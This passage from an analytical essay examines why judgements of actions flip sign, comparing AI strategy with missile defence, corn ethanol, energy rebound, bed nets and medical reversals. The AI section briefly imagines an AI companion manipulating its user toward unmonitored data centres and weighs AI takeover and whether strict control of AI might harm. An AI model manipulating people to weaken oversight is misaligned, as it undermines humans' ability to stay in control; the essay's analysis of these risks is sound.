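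Other critics reject the argument because they doubt each of its premises more than they doubt that some actions are better than others. DiGiovanni answers that nobody can simply see which action has the better total consequences, because that requires weighing a very complex set of effects.

A more practical reply is that cluelessness can't matter, because it gives no reason to act differently. If impartial reasons favour nothing, a person might as well act on their best guess in case they aren't clueless. Another commenter answered that if the reasoning behind the best guess is faulty, the guess has no support. The practical reply works for someone choosing between two safety projects on impartial grounds alone. It is weaker for someone choosing between a safety project and caring for a sick relative, because DiGiovanni's argument removes the impartial case for the project but not compassion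 as a reason to care for the relative.

In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, held a competition for critiques of the argument. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that the competition drew 76 entries and that Elliott Thornley won first prize. It also reports that the judges saw some promise in the winning essays but hadn't significantly changed their minds, and that they did not award a separate prize of up to $50,000. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so their verdict is weak evidence about how strong the critiques were.

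People who reject different parts of the argument may also act differently. DiGiovanni suggests that those willing to set aside the consequences they are clueless about should arguably favour near-term causes. Those who insist on a best guess about everything should take even far-fetched considerations into account. They should expect many more reversals than the first group, because every new far-fetched consideration is a reason to reconsider.

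### What people believe about AI

AI raises unusual questions about whose interests count. If AI systems can suffer or flourish, they are moral patients, meaning their welfare matters for its own sake. Suppose that keeping AI systems under strict control does 10 units of good for people, but would do 40 units of harm to the systems if they can suffer. The expected effect of strict control is good if the probability that they can suffer is below 25 percent, and bad if it is higher. No accepted test can settle that probability, so a persuasive essay might be enough to move someone's estimate from one side of 25 percent to the other and reverse their conclusion about strict control.

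Concern for AI systems can also backfire. DiGiovanni gives the example of campaigning for the welfare of digital minds, which might make an AI takeover easier by winning human sympathy for the systems. Karnofsky has a similar worry about AI companions, and imagines one telling its user that the world is unfair to them both and that they deserve unmonitored data centres. If many people were devoted to their companions, he thinks, such appeals could make it harder for humans to stay in charge. But these risks do not show that AI systems have no interests, and a society that ignored those interests for the sake of safety might be doing serious harm.

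People also disagree about whether a takeover by humans or by AI would be worse. Karnofsky says a human who seized control of the world might be more likely than an AI to inflict suffering deliberately. He also wonders whether some AI systems might turn out better than people, in which case techniques for keeping them under control would have done harm. He doesn't claim this is likely, only that nobody should be confident about it. The dispute over whether to centralise control of AI depends partly on which kind of takeover would be worse.

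With the values in DiGiovanni's first example, moving one percentage point of probability from rogue AI to benevolent humans adds 0.013, while moving it to malevolent humans subtracts 0.009. If the probability moved by work that prevents an AI takeover is split between these two groups, the work does good only if benevolent humans get at least 41 percent of it. Someone who thinks any human government is better than AI would count the work as good whoever takes over instead.

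Narayanan and Kapoor question whether an AI takeover is a realistic prospect. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat AI as "normal technology", which for them includes electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to take decades, because organisations have to change how they work before they benefit from it, and because safety concerns slow adoption where mistakes could do serious harm. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. They expect people to remain in control, and regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem, though an important one.

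If they are right, drastic measures against an uncontrollable AI would "make things much worse". They object especially to nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences and bans on publishing model weights. They argue that such policies would reduce competition and leave many products dependent on the same few models, so attackers could exploit one flaw in all of them, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only a few companies' researchers would have the access needed for safety work. Publishing models would spread the ability to defend against misuse.

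Narayanan and Kapoor accept that these verdicts reverse if AI becomes an uncontrollable superintelligence. Nonproliferation might then help contain it, and open release might let it loose. They don't think compromise would solve the problem. They also don't think anyone can estimate the probability of each future, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They prefer policies that help in either case, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and requirements to report harmful incidents.

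They also recommend cautiously promoting competition and open models for now, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. But nobody can take back a published model. If there is a fair chance that they are wrong about AI, their own preference for policies that do no harm in either future counts against releasing the most capable models.

### A shorter horizon and one agreed goal

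If long horizons caused most reversals, judging actions only by their effects over the next few decades should remove most of them. It does so for arguments about bed nets, where most of the uncertainty concerns later generations. It removes fewer reversals in AI strategy, because many people expect the dangerous events to happen within those decades.

The table applies this reasoning to five actions whose signs people dispute. It assumes that very advanced AI arrives within thirty years. The last column also assumes agreement that the only goal is to prevent humans from permanently losing control of AI.

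| Action | Could the sign still reverse if only thirty years count? | Could it still reverse if everyone also shared that goal? |
|---|---|---|
| A careful developer pauses alone | Yes | Yes, if careless rivals take the lead |
| Researchers solve safety problems that leaders already recognise | Yes | Yes, if leaders then release systems too early |
| The United States limits chip sales to China | Yes | Yes, if China's response makes the race more dangerous |
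| Governments merge the leading projects | Yes | Probably not, since seizures of power no longer count |
| Developers keep AI systems under strict control | Yes, if the systems have interests of their own | Much less easily, since those interests no longer count |

Shortening the horizon settles none of these five disputes, while agreeing on the goal settles or greatly narrows two. These are judgements about examples that people already argue over, so they aren't an estimate for the whole field. They would change if very advanced AI takes longer than thirty years, because most of the effects people now argue about would fall outside that period.

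DiGiovanni's own examples also show how much depends on the goal. His series gives three pairs of examples, each with one positive and one negative result. If everyone counted only futures in which humans, good or bad, stay in control, and gave all other futures a value of zero, all six results would be positive, because the research raises the chance of a benevolent human future in each. But the ranges he thinks reasonable also allow the research to lower that chance by half a percentage point, which could make the net effect negative. Even with an agreed goal, people would still disagree about what the research does, which depends on matters such as how developers respond to it.

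The choice of goal and the choice of horizon can each change whether an action counts as beneficial or harmful, so both pass the first test. They can do this even when everyone agrees about the facts, whereas a disagreement about how rivals would respond is a disagreement about the facts.

On the second test, Karnofsky's point about scope isn't specific to AI, since it also applies to bed nets. It does help explain why AI strategy seems more prone to reversals, because people in AI more often choose to count consequences over billions of years.

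Coalitions want opposite things in AI strategy, as they do in immigration and abortion but not in malaria control. Most people know which side they are on in disputes over immigration or abortion, but people who share the same basic values may not know which side those values support in AI. That depends on whether AI systems can suffer, whether people can control them, and what kind of people would be in charge if AI systems were not. People can therefore change sides when their beliefs about AI change, even if their values stay the same.

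## The same mechanisms in nuclear strategy, climate policy and global health

If long causal chains, rival responses and missing feedback produce reversals in AI strategy, they should also produce them in other fields. Missile defence, corn ethanol and mosquito nets are good test cases because, in each, critics argued that a proposal that seemed plainly helpful would backfire. These are famous cases, not a random sample, so they can show which mechanisms operate outside AI but not how often.

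### Missile defence and the arms race

In the 1960s the US Army was developing Nike-X, a system of radars and interceptor missiles to destroy incoming nuclear warheads. The country's top military officers wanted to start deploying it, but in late 1966 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, advised against using it to protect cities from the Soviet Union. His *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* estimates how many Americans would die if the Soviet Union struck first in 1976.

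| Defence | Approximate cost | Deaths if the Soviet Union does not respond | Deaths if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 million | 100 million |
| Lighter, with extra protection for 25 cities | $10 billion | 15 million | 90 million |
| Heavier, with extra protection for 50 cities | $20 billion | 10 million | 75 million |

McNamara called the idea that the Soviet Union would not respond to American missile defences "a most unrealistic assumption". Soviet leaders relied on the threat of retaliation to deter an attack. If the United States struck first, the defences would cut American deaths from that retaliation from 80 million to 15 million or even 5 million, and Soviet leaders could no longer count on the threat. They could restore it with about 200 extra mobile missiles against the lighter defence or 650 against the heavier one.

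In these estimates, the response cancels 88 percent of the lighter defence's benefit and 72 percent of the heavier one's, but both would still reduce deaths in a war. McNamara objected that both countries would spend a great deal for almost no gain in security. A defence would raise expected deaths only if it also made war more likely. The lighter defence would cut American deaths in a war from 100 million to 90 million, so it would have to increase the chance of war by more than a ninth, and the heavier one by more than a third.

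A missile defence could make war more likely by increasing the advantage of striking first. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and one builds a defence that can stop 200. If its rival launches all its warheads, 800 still get through. But if the defended country strikes first and destroys 850 of its rival's warheads, it can stop the remaining 150. In a crisis, the rival therefore has a reason to fire before it loses its missiles.

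American officials later ran into this problem while trying to reassure Russia. According to leaked documents described by Gronlund and Wright in *Physics and National Security of Missiles, Mines, and Morality*, the officials argued in January 2000 that a planned defence would not threaten Russia as long as Russia kept at least 1,000 warheads and could launch them promptly on warning of an attack. But a country that launches on warning might start a war because of a false alarm, so the officials' reassurance relied on a dangerous practice.

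The cost of the race also depended on how many American deaths Soviet leaders thought they needed to threaten, which the Americans could not observe. McNamara estimated that the Soviet Union could offset each dollar of American defence with 25 cents if 22 million deaths were enough, but would have to spend about $1.67 if it needed 66 million. An American who raised their guess of this number could go from thinking the defence hopeless to thinking the United States could win the spending race.

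The effect of missile defence also depended on what the interceptors protected. McNamara favoured a limited system costing about $4 billion, partly to protect American missiles in their silos. Defending silos makes American retaliation more certain but leaves American cities exposed, so it gives the other side less to fear. The same system also seemed worthwhile for protecting cities against a small Chinese force. Against 75 Chinese missiles, he expected it to cut American deaths from 10 million to 1 million. McNamara announced a light deployment in September 1967 but warned of an "action-reaction phenomenon" if the United States built a heavy one (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967).

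### The 1972 treaty and the end of it

While the Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow, American planners drew up a strike to overwhelm it. The plan involved more than 100 land-based missiles, and the Federation of American Scientists reports an estimate of about 130 warheads in total. *The Protection Paradox* (Kristensen, McKinzie and Norris, 2004) found from declassified documents that the planners treated the interceptors and radars as high-priority nuclear targets. The defences therefore attracted warheads to Moscow, but whether they would have led to more or fewer deaths in a war is unknown. The American response is documented, but the claim that the defences would have made Moscow less safe is still only an argument.

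McNamara put the case against defences to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in June 1967. It was not obvious to Kosygin that defences could be provocative, and the National Security Archive (2021) describes him as "bemused". Five years later both governments accepted the argument, agreeing in the preamble to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that limiting defences would be "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". Each country could defend its capital and one missile field, with up to 100 interceptors at each, but not its whole territory (Federation of American Scientists, *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*). The two governments later reduced the allowance to one site each. In 1969 the United States had approved a system mainly to defend its missiles, which it later mothballed, according to *Putin and Missile Defense Malaise*.

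The treaty limited defences but did not end the offensive race. *US ballistic missile defenses, 2019* (2019) argues that the wish to overwhelm defences had helped prompt the development of missiles with several warheads each, which led to a massive build-up in the 1970s and 1980s. Much of that build-up came after the treaty had limited the defences said to be driving it. The build-up might have been larger without the treaty, but technology and rivalry were clearly driving it too.

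President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. Russia responded the next day by declaring that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. But the number of deployed weapons did not rise, although the simplest version of McNamara's argument would suggest that it should have. The two countries had just agreed to cut their deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each, and in 2010 they agreed to a limit of 1,550.

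Russia's response was more visible in the kinds of weapons it built. In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin unveiled a nuclear-powered cruise missile, an underwater nuclear drone and a gliding warhead, all suited to evading defences, and blamed the American withdrawal. China, which has also worried about American defences, has expanded its arsenal from a few hundred warheads to about 600. It is hard to know how much of this was a response to defences, because Russia was replacing ageing Soviet missiles anyway and China had grown much richer.

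The United States built only 44 long-range interceptors, aimed at a small attack from a country such as North Korea. Nearly 15 years after the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that favours stronger defences, pointed out that Americans were still exposed to Russian missiles while Russia continued a massive modernisation programme. If Russia modernises whether or not the United States defends itself, American restraint has achieved little. The opposite reading is that Russia was preparing for what the American system might become.

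The last treaty limiting the two countries' strategic warheads expired in February 2026. Sixty years after McNamara's memorandum, analysts still disagree about whether a nationwide defence would make the United States safer, and the argument now concerns Golden Dome, a planned American system. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, point to the weapons that Russia and China have developed since 2002 and argue that the project would increase the threat to the United States. Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026) warns that it could cause an arms race without delivering the promised protection.

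### The security dilemma

Missile defence is one case of a general problem in international politics. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argued that many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but it could use the same navy to raid other countries' coasts and seize their colonies. Since no world government can guarantee their safety, states have to prepare for what their neighbours could do, however peaceful those neighbours' intentions.

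The security dilemma doesn't always produce a sign reversal. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author reasoned that Britain would gain if it built a railway and Russia did not. If both built railways, Britain would be no better off, and its only loss would be the large sum it had spent. The author did not consider the case in which neither country built one.

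Jervis thought two conditions determine how bad the dilemma becomes: whether attack is easier than defence, and whether other states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. If attack is easier and the preparations look alike, even states that only want to keep what they have will arm heavily, and may strike first. He thought Europe before the First World War came close to this. If defence is easier and looks different from preparation for attack, peaceful states can protect themselves without alarming anyone. He thought most of history lies between these two cases, with defence usually easier but hard to distinguish from preparation for attack.

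Nuclear weapons change which preparations count as defensive. When peace depends on each side's ability to retaliate, a country that protects its cities threatens the other side, because it might then be able to attack without suffering retaliation. Submarine missiles that can destroy cities but are too inaccurate to hit most military targets count as defensive, since they are useful mainly for retaliation. Jervis called this a "reversal of common sense". Someone who doesn't think peace rests on retaliation has no reason to accept the reversal.

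Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, dispute part of the standard picture. In their model, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Both are best off when defence has a large advantage, and as attack becomes easier, their welfare first falls and then recovers somewhat. When attack has a large advantage, a small improvement in defence could leave both states worse off, though a large enough one would help. Stafford and colleagues, who include Trager and Dafoe, found something similar for safety research on dangerous technology.

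### Corn ethanol and the land it displaces

Biofuels show that people's responses to a policy can reverse its effect even when no opponent is trying to reverse it. Corn absorbs carbon dioxide as it grows, so ethanol made from it seemed to add less to global warming than gasoline. Searchinger, Heimlich and colleagues (2008), in *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases*, started from a standard model in which corn ethanol emitted 74 grams of greenhouse gases per megajoule (counted as carbon dioxide), 20 percent less than gasoline's 92. When they added the emissions from land that farmers would clear to replace the diverted corn, the saving became an increase.

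The chain runs through world food markets. They considered an increase of 56 billion litres in annual American ethanol production, which would take 12.8 million hectares of corn land:

1. A by-product of ethanol replaces about a third of the lost animal feed, which reduces the need for new crops.
2. The price of corn rises by 40 percent, and people eat slightly less meat and grain.
3. American corn exports fall by 62 percent.
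4. Farmers elsewhere plant more to fill the gap, often with lower yields, and clear forest and grassland to do it.

The result is 10.8 million hectares of new cropland, including 2.8 million in Brazil and 2.3 million in China and India. Each hectare releases an average of 351 tonnes of greenhouse gases, mostly soon after farmers clear it. With land-use change included, corn ethanol's emissions are 177 grams per megajoule over 30 years, 93 percent more than gasoline's.

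A hectare of corn grown for ethanol saves about 1.8 tonnes of emissions a year, or 54 tonnes over 30 years. Farmers replace each diverted hectare with about 0.84 hectares of new cropland, and converting that land releases about 296 tonnes. The new cropland covers less area than the land diverted, but its emissions are over five times the 30-year saving, far more than enough to turn the saving into a net increase. Ethanol would need about 165 years to offset the 296 tonnes, close to the 167 years that Searchinger and colleagues report.

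They also tried assumptions more favourable to ethanol, supposing that higher prices would raise yields enough to supply a fifth of the replacement grain, that each cleared hectare would release half as much carbon, and that better technology would double ethanol's direct saving to 40 percent. The payback period fell to 34 years, so ethanol still did slight harm over 30 years. Dumortier et al. (2009) found that the payback period could range from 31 to 180 years depending on assumptions about yields and land. A fuel with a payback period of 31 years does net harm over 30 years but net good over 50, so near the bottom of this range, whether ethanol helps or harms depends on the time horizon.

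Later estimates of the land-use emissions were mostly much lower. Thomas Hertel and colleagues arrived at 27 grams per megajoule in 2010, about a quarter of the original figure. California's regulators used 30 grams in 2009 and about 20 from 2015. Melissa Scully and colleagues put the figure at about 4 grams in 2021. The table compares these estimates with the emissions that would cancel ethanol's direct saving, which are 18 grams if the saving is 20 percent and 37 grams if it is 40 percent. The comparison is rough because the estimates use slightly different methods of counting emissions.

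| Estimate | Land-use emissions, grams per megajoule | Ethanol with a 20 percent direct saving | Ethanol with a 40 percent direct saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searchinger and colleagues, 2008 | 104 | Worse than gasoline | Worse |
| California, 2009 | 30 | Worse | Better |
| Hertel and colleagues, 2010 | 27 | Worse | Better |
| California, 2015 | 20 | Slightly worse | Better |
| Scully and colleagues, 2021 | 4 | Better | Better |

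The original estimate was so far above the threshold that a fivefold fall did not by itself make ethanol look better for the climate than gasoline. But ethanol plants have also become more efficient, and together the two changes can reverse the conclusion again. The question remains open. In 2022 Tyler Lark and colleagues used records of American land and fertiliser use after Congress expanded its biofuel mandate to conclude that ethanol produced under the mandate was probably at least 24 percent worse for the climate than gasoline. Other modellers disputed this. In 2025 Congress excluded indirect land-use change from the emissions calculation for one tax credit, which did not change the actual emissions.

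Researchers can measure yields, prices and forest loss, so they have far more data than anyone has on AI rivals. But they can't observe how much forest farmers would have cleared without the ethanol programme. Whether a biofuel raises or lowers emissions also varies by crop, and fuel made from waste avoids the problem of displaced farming. Searchinger and colleagues estimated that Brazilian sugarcane ethanol would repay its carbon in 4 years if the cane replaced only tropical grazing land, but in 45 if the displaced ranchers then cleared rainforest.

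The conclusion also depends on the goal. If governments stopped farmers from clearing land, more of ethanol's climate benefit would come from people eating less as food prices rose. Searchinger and colleagues calculated that about half of the drop in meat and dairy consumption in their scenario reflected poorer diets in developing countries. If the only goal is to cut emissions, those poorer diets count as a gain.

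### Rebound in energy use

Most responses in climate policy are smaller. When a car uses less fuel per kilometre, driving becomes cheaper, so people drive a little more. The rebound effect is the share of the expected saving that this extra driving cancels. If a more efficient car should save 100 litres a year and the rebound is 20 percent, it saves 80. Efficiency raises energy use only if the rebound exceeds 100 percent. William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that this would happen with coal as steam engines became more efficient.

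Kenneth Small and Kurt Van Dender studied driving in American states from 1966 to 2001 and estimated a long-run rebound of about 22 percent. For the last five years of that period, when incomes were higher, the estimate was only about 11 percent, presumably because richer drivers pay less attention to the cost of fuel. In a 2013 review, Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues put the rebound from consumers' behaviour at 5 to 30 percent, and the total including effects on the wider economy at no more than 60 percent.

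Economy-wide estimates are harder to make, and some are higher. Stephan Bruns, Alessio Moneta and David Stern estimated a rebound of about 100 percent within four years for the United States. If they are right, efficiency improvements save almost no energy in the long run. Even so, the improvements don't greatly increase energy use, and people still gain from cheaper heating and travel.

Reversals do happen in particular programmes. From 2009 Mexico helped households replace old refrigerators and air conditioners with efficient ones. Lucas Davis, Alan Fuchs and Paul Gertler compared the electricity bills of participating households with those of similar households that did not take part. New refrigerators cut electricity use by about 8 percent, a quarter of what planners had predicted. New air conditioners increased it, the reverse of what was intended, probably because households ran them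 more. Families who could now afford to stay cool may still have been better off.

Fuel efficiency can lead people to drive more, and biofuels can lead farmers to clear forest, but the harm from each unit of response differs, as it does between careful and careless rivals. An extra kilometre of driving burns about as much fuel as any other kilometre in the same car, whereas clearing a hectare of forest releases hundreds of times more carbon than a hectare of ethanol corn saves in a year.

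### Bed nets

Malaria-carrying mosquitoes mostly bite at night, and an insecticide-treated net protects a sleeping child by blocking them and killing those that land on it. The causal chain is short, people agree on the goal, and nobody is trying to make the nets fail.

Researchers have also measured the result directly. Joanna Pryce, Marty Richardson and Christian Lengeler pooled the trials in a Cochrane review. In five trials with about 200,000 participants, nets cut child deaths from all causes by 17 percent compared with no nets, or about 5.6 fewer deaths a year for every 1,000 children protected. Counting deaths from all causes includes any fatal side effects that occur during the trial, even ones nobody anticipated.

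People have worried that bed nets would backfire, and each worry has the same form as an argument in AI strategy. One worry was that families would not value free nets and would leave them unused. Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas tested this in Kenyan clinics by randomly varying the price for pregnant women. Women who got free nets were as likely to use them as women who had paid, but charging about 60 cents cut the share who took a net by 60 percentage points. A fee meant to encourage use would have left many more women without protection.

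In a large trial in western Kenya, nets also seemed to protect neighbours who didn't have them, although another worry had been that nets would send mosquitoes to bite those neighbours. Children without nets who lived within about 300 metres of villages with nets were less likely to die, apparently because the nets killed so many mosquitoes.

The hardest worry to test was that protected children would not build up immunity and would die of malaria later. If every death were only postponed, the benefit would largely vanish. The first follow-ups, over about six or seven years, found no sign of this. In 2022, Günther Fink and colleagues reported on more than 6,000 Tanzanians born around 2000. Those who had usually slept under treated nets as small children were about 40 percent less likely to have died by early adulthood. The study found no evidence that early protection raised the risk of dying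 later, but the comparison was not randomised, and its estimate for deaths after the age of five was too imprecise to rule out some delayed harm.

Global health does not always correct mistaken fears quickly, since the immunity question took two decades to resolve fully. The difference is that each worry led to a study that could answer it. Medicine still has many reversals, but trials expose them. The nets do lose effectiveness as mosquitoes become resistant to the insecticide, so researchers tested nets with a second insecticide. In a Tanzanian trial, these cut malaria cases among children by 44 percent over two years compared with standard nets, and the World Health Organization recommended them in 2023.

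### The four fields compared

The table rates AI strategy and the three fields on each explanation. The ratings are judgements about the cases above, and other parts of the same fields would be rated differently. Vaccination, for example, has organised opponents.

| | AI strategy | Nuclear strategy | Climate policy | Global health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain length | Long: safety work helps only if developers and governments later act on it | Medium: interceptors work directly, but their value depends on the rival's plans | Long for biofuels, which act through world food markets; short for efficiency | Short: a net protects the child under it |
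| Strategic opponents | Strong: rival developers, states and campaigns respond on purpose | Strong: each side tries to cancel the other's gains | Weak in these cases: farmers and drivers respond to prices | Almost none: mosquitoes adapt but don't plan |
| Near-zero-sum contest | Yes: rivals compete for the lead, but all could lose in a catastrophe | Yes: rivals compete for advantage, but all would lose in a nuclear war | Mostly no: lower emissions help everyone, though countries argue over costs | No: nets can protect the neighbours too |
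| Interacting variables | Strong: the value of delay depends on how many projects lead | Strong: the value of defence depends on the rival's arsenal | Medium: the value of a biofuel depends on the crop and the land it displaces | Weak: resistance and local malaria rates mostly change the size of the benefit |
| Feedback | Poor: the outcome that matters lies ahead, and labs keep plans private | Poor on war, better on arsenals: governments can count many missiles | Medium: researchers can measure land and fuel use but not the world without the policy | Good: trials count deaths |
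| Agreement on goals | Low: people disagree about who should control AI and whose interests count | Medium: nearly all want to avoid nuclear war, but they disagree about seeking superiority | Medium: cutting emissions competes with farm incomes and energy security | High: nearly all want fewer children to die |

Of the three fields, nuclear strategy has the most in common with AI strategy. Both have deliberate opponents, a contest that everybody could lose, interacting variables and little feedback on the outcome that matters most. A rival can't easily tell whether a new data centre will serve safety research, commercial customers or a rush to build stronger systems, just as Soviet planners could not be sure what American defences were for. In Jervis's terms, offensive and defensive preparations in AI look alike. Nobody knows yet whether very advanced AI will favour attack or defence.

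AI strategy is harder than nuclear strategy in one respect. Nuclear weapons already existed, so McNamara could estimate how many warheads each side would have and how many people they would kill. His figures were rough, and he warned that small changes in forces altered them a great deal. AI strategists have no comparable figures for the systems they fear, because nobody has built those systems.

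AI differs from the other three fields in two ways. The technology itself might end up in control, whereas missiles cannot take control even if both sides lose a nuclear war. The technology might also have interests that count morally. Neither possibility arises for missile interceptors, ethanol or bed nets, although people who work on farm animal welfare also face the question of whose interests count. Both features can change whether people judge work such as controlling AI systems to be helpful or harmful, so they are the best candidates for an AI-specific cause of reversals.

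The table does not rank the fields by how often reversals occur, because a single response that does enough harm can matter more than several weaker mechanisms. In McNamara's estimates, a determined opponent cancelled most of the benefit of missile defence but did not reverse it, while in Searchinger's, farmers who were not trying to defeat the policy turned a 20 percent saving into a 93 percent increase.

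## Are reversals more common in AI strategy than elsewhere?

Famous cases such as missile defence and corn ethanol can't show how often judgements reverse in a field, because nobody collects the proposals whose benefit or harm was never in doubt.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison starts with a list of proposals that somebody drew up without knowing which ones people would later dispute. The list supplies the denominator. If people reversed their judgements R times, the list has n proposals, and somebody followed them for t years, the rate is

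R / (n · t)

A field with 5 reversals among 50 proposals over 5 years has a rate of 2 reversals per 100 proposals a year. A field with 100 reversals among 500 proposals over 10 years has the same rate, although it would seem twenty times worse by count alone.

The comparison also needs a rule for whose judgement counts, the group's or each individual's. Suppose 60 of 100 experts favour a proposal, and five years later 20 of them have turned against it while 20 former opponents now support it. The majority is the same size, but 40 people have reversed their judgement. Researchers would have to ask the same people twice to notice this. They would also have to compare reversals of the same grade, rather than a forum argument in one field with a clinical trial in the other.

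A brief search found no dataset of this kind for AI strategy, and no survey asking experts how often they had changed their minds about whether a proposal does good. Either may exist, perhaps inside a company or foundation.

The closest match is the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which the think tank Rethink Priorities ran in October and November 2022. It asked 229 people who knew the field how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 goals, and 107 replied. The goals were more specific than "reduce the risk of accidents" but less specific than a single project. The list could supply the denominator for a reversal rate, but the survey recorded opinions only once, so it can't show whether they changed. Readers also have to request the results. A Rethink Priorities team member later wrote that the survey might now seem to have odd omissions because it came before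 ChatGPT.

Another survey suggests that many judgements in the field are fairly settled. GovAI asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 50 statements about what the leading companies should do. The 51 who replied agreed, on average, with every statement, and 98 percent agreed that companies should assess risks before releasing a system and let third parties audit their models. But respondents may have supported a practice in principle without weighing its side effects, and a single survey can't detect changes of mind.

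### What medical reversals measure

Medicine has the best-known counts of reversals. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of articles in one leading medical journal and found 363 that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40 percent) reversed the practice, 138 reaffirmed it and 79 were inconclusive. This might suggest that doctors are wrong about two in five practices.

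The reversal rate depends heavily on the denominator. Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, found 396 reversals among 3,017 randomised trials, or 13 percent. But 1,373 of those trials tested new practices, so they could not reverse established ones. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, a study of cancer journals from 2009 to 2018, found a lower rate. The table divides each study's reversals by three different totals.

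| Study | Reversals | Share of all articles | Share of tests of any medical practice | Share of tests of established practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | 146 | 7% | 11% | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 396 | 6% | 13% | 24% |
| *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* | 64 | 1% | 4% | 13% |

Researchers are more likely to test practices they doubt, and editors choose which results to publish, so none of these figures is the share of all medical practices that are mistaken.

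The larger problem is that a reversal in medicine usually means something different from a reversal in AI strategy. Herrera-Perez and colleagues call a practice reversed if trials find it "no better than a prior or lesser standard of care". One of their examples is the cancer drug bevacizumab, which American regulators approved in 2008 for advanced breast cancer. Later evidence showed that it did not help patients live longer, so the judgement of its benefit went from positive to roughly zero. In most of the arguments about AI strategy, the judgement goes from good to bad.

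Some medical reversals are sign reversals once side effects and price are counted, because a useless drug with serious side effects and a high price does more harm than good. Occasionally the direct effect itself is the opposite of the one intended. In one trial of people trying to lose weight, those who wore an activity tracker lost less than those who didn't. The reviews don't include a count of such reversals.

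Some of these observed reversals are uncertain. Systematic reviews, which pool the evidence from several trials, confirmed 53 percent of the 396 and were inconclusive about 28 percent. The rest had no such review. Still, medicine has hundreds of observed reversals, and nobody has measured one in AI strategy from start to finish. Comparing the 40 percent figure with a list of arguments about AI would therefore not show which field is more often wrong.

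### Asking for the clearest example

DiGiovanni's case that people can't tell which actions do good relies partly on a history of considerations that reversed whether an action seemed good or bad. Tremlett and DiGiovanni invited Effective Altruism Forum readers to question that case in *AMA* (July 2026). Ben West, who has followed effective altruism for more than a decade, asked for the clearest such reversal DiGiovanni knew of.

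West's strict definition required a person to have a narrow range of estimates for the action's value before the new consideration, and another narrow range centred on a value of the opposite sign afterwards. He also excluded cases such as rescuing the young Hitler from drowning, where nobody had any reason to expect the harm.

DiGiovanni thought this bar was too high. Suppose someone's estimates for an action range from −20 to +22, and a new consideration shifts that range to between −22 and +20. The centre moves only from +1 to −1, and West would not count it. DiGiovanni would still see it as some evidence that the first verdict depended on arbitrary choices about how to weigh unknown effects.

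The choice between these two rules could determine which field ranks first for reversals. Estimates in AI strategy tend to be wide and close to zero, so small shifts often reverse them, and many of these reversals would count under the looser rule. Almost none would count under the strict rule, because few people in the field have narrow estimates to begin with. But doctors are often confident in an established treatment, so medicine would have more candidates under the strict rule.

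DiGiovanni did offer one example that might meet the strict rule, from animal welfare. Many people who care about animals thought persuading others to eat less beef was clearly good. Then they learned of the small animal replacement problem. People who give up beef may eat more chicken or fish, and it takes many more of these animals to produce the same amount of meat.

If one cow provides as much meat as 150 chickens, and people replace a fifth of the beef they give up with chicken, then sparing one cow means killing 30 more chickens. The campaign does net harm to animals if a chicken's suffering counts for more than a thirtieth of a cow's. This is the same condition that makes a careful developer's restraint backfire, here with r = 0.2 and a value of c that depends on how much a chicken matters. Someone concerned only about greenhouse gases could still support the campaign.

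DiGiovanni, who has argued hardest from the history of sign changes, took his clearest example from outside AI, though West had not asked about AI in particular. He attributes the lack of clear flips to the fact that people who aim to improve the far future usually admit to being very uncertain, so they rarely have a confident verdict to overturn. That is plausible, but it also means that the lack of clear flips is little evidence either way.

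### New considerations or old ones misjudged

In his reply, West argued that most of DiGiovanni's examples weren't discoveries. One was the worry that campaigning about AI risk would draw people into building AI. Bostrom had coined the phrase "attention hazard" in 2011, and West remembered being told at a 2015 conference that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, did net harm for this reason. In West's view, people had known of the risk and "mis-estimated" it. He also thought he had first read about the replacement problem in a 2007 post.

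DiGiovanni had already said something similar in *Quotes*, that nearly all the backfire effects collected there were known before. But he replied to West that people had known of them only in general terms. They knew that publicity could backfire but not exactly how, so they gave the danger too little weight. He counts such cases as evidence that more surprises are coming.

This disagreement matters more for why reversals happen than for how often they happen. Someone who turns against an action after learning that a familiar risk is three times as large as they thought has reversed their judgement just as fully as someone who does so after learning of a new risk. If West is right, though, the remedy is to better measure dangers people already know about, and reversals would seem to result more from poor feedback than from an endless supply of unimagined effects. West's account relies on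 his own memory, and people tend to believe in hindsight that they foresaw events, but the dates of published work support part of it.

DiGiovanni's reply also makes his claim hard to test. Almost any harm fits under some broad heading that people had already thought of, such as "publicity could backfire". Nearly every mistake is therefore evidence of undiscovered considerations if such coarse awareness counts as unawareness, and hardly any mistake is if it doesn't.

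### Eight ways to do harm, sorted

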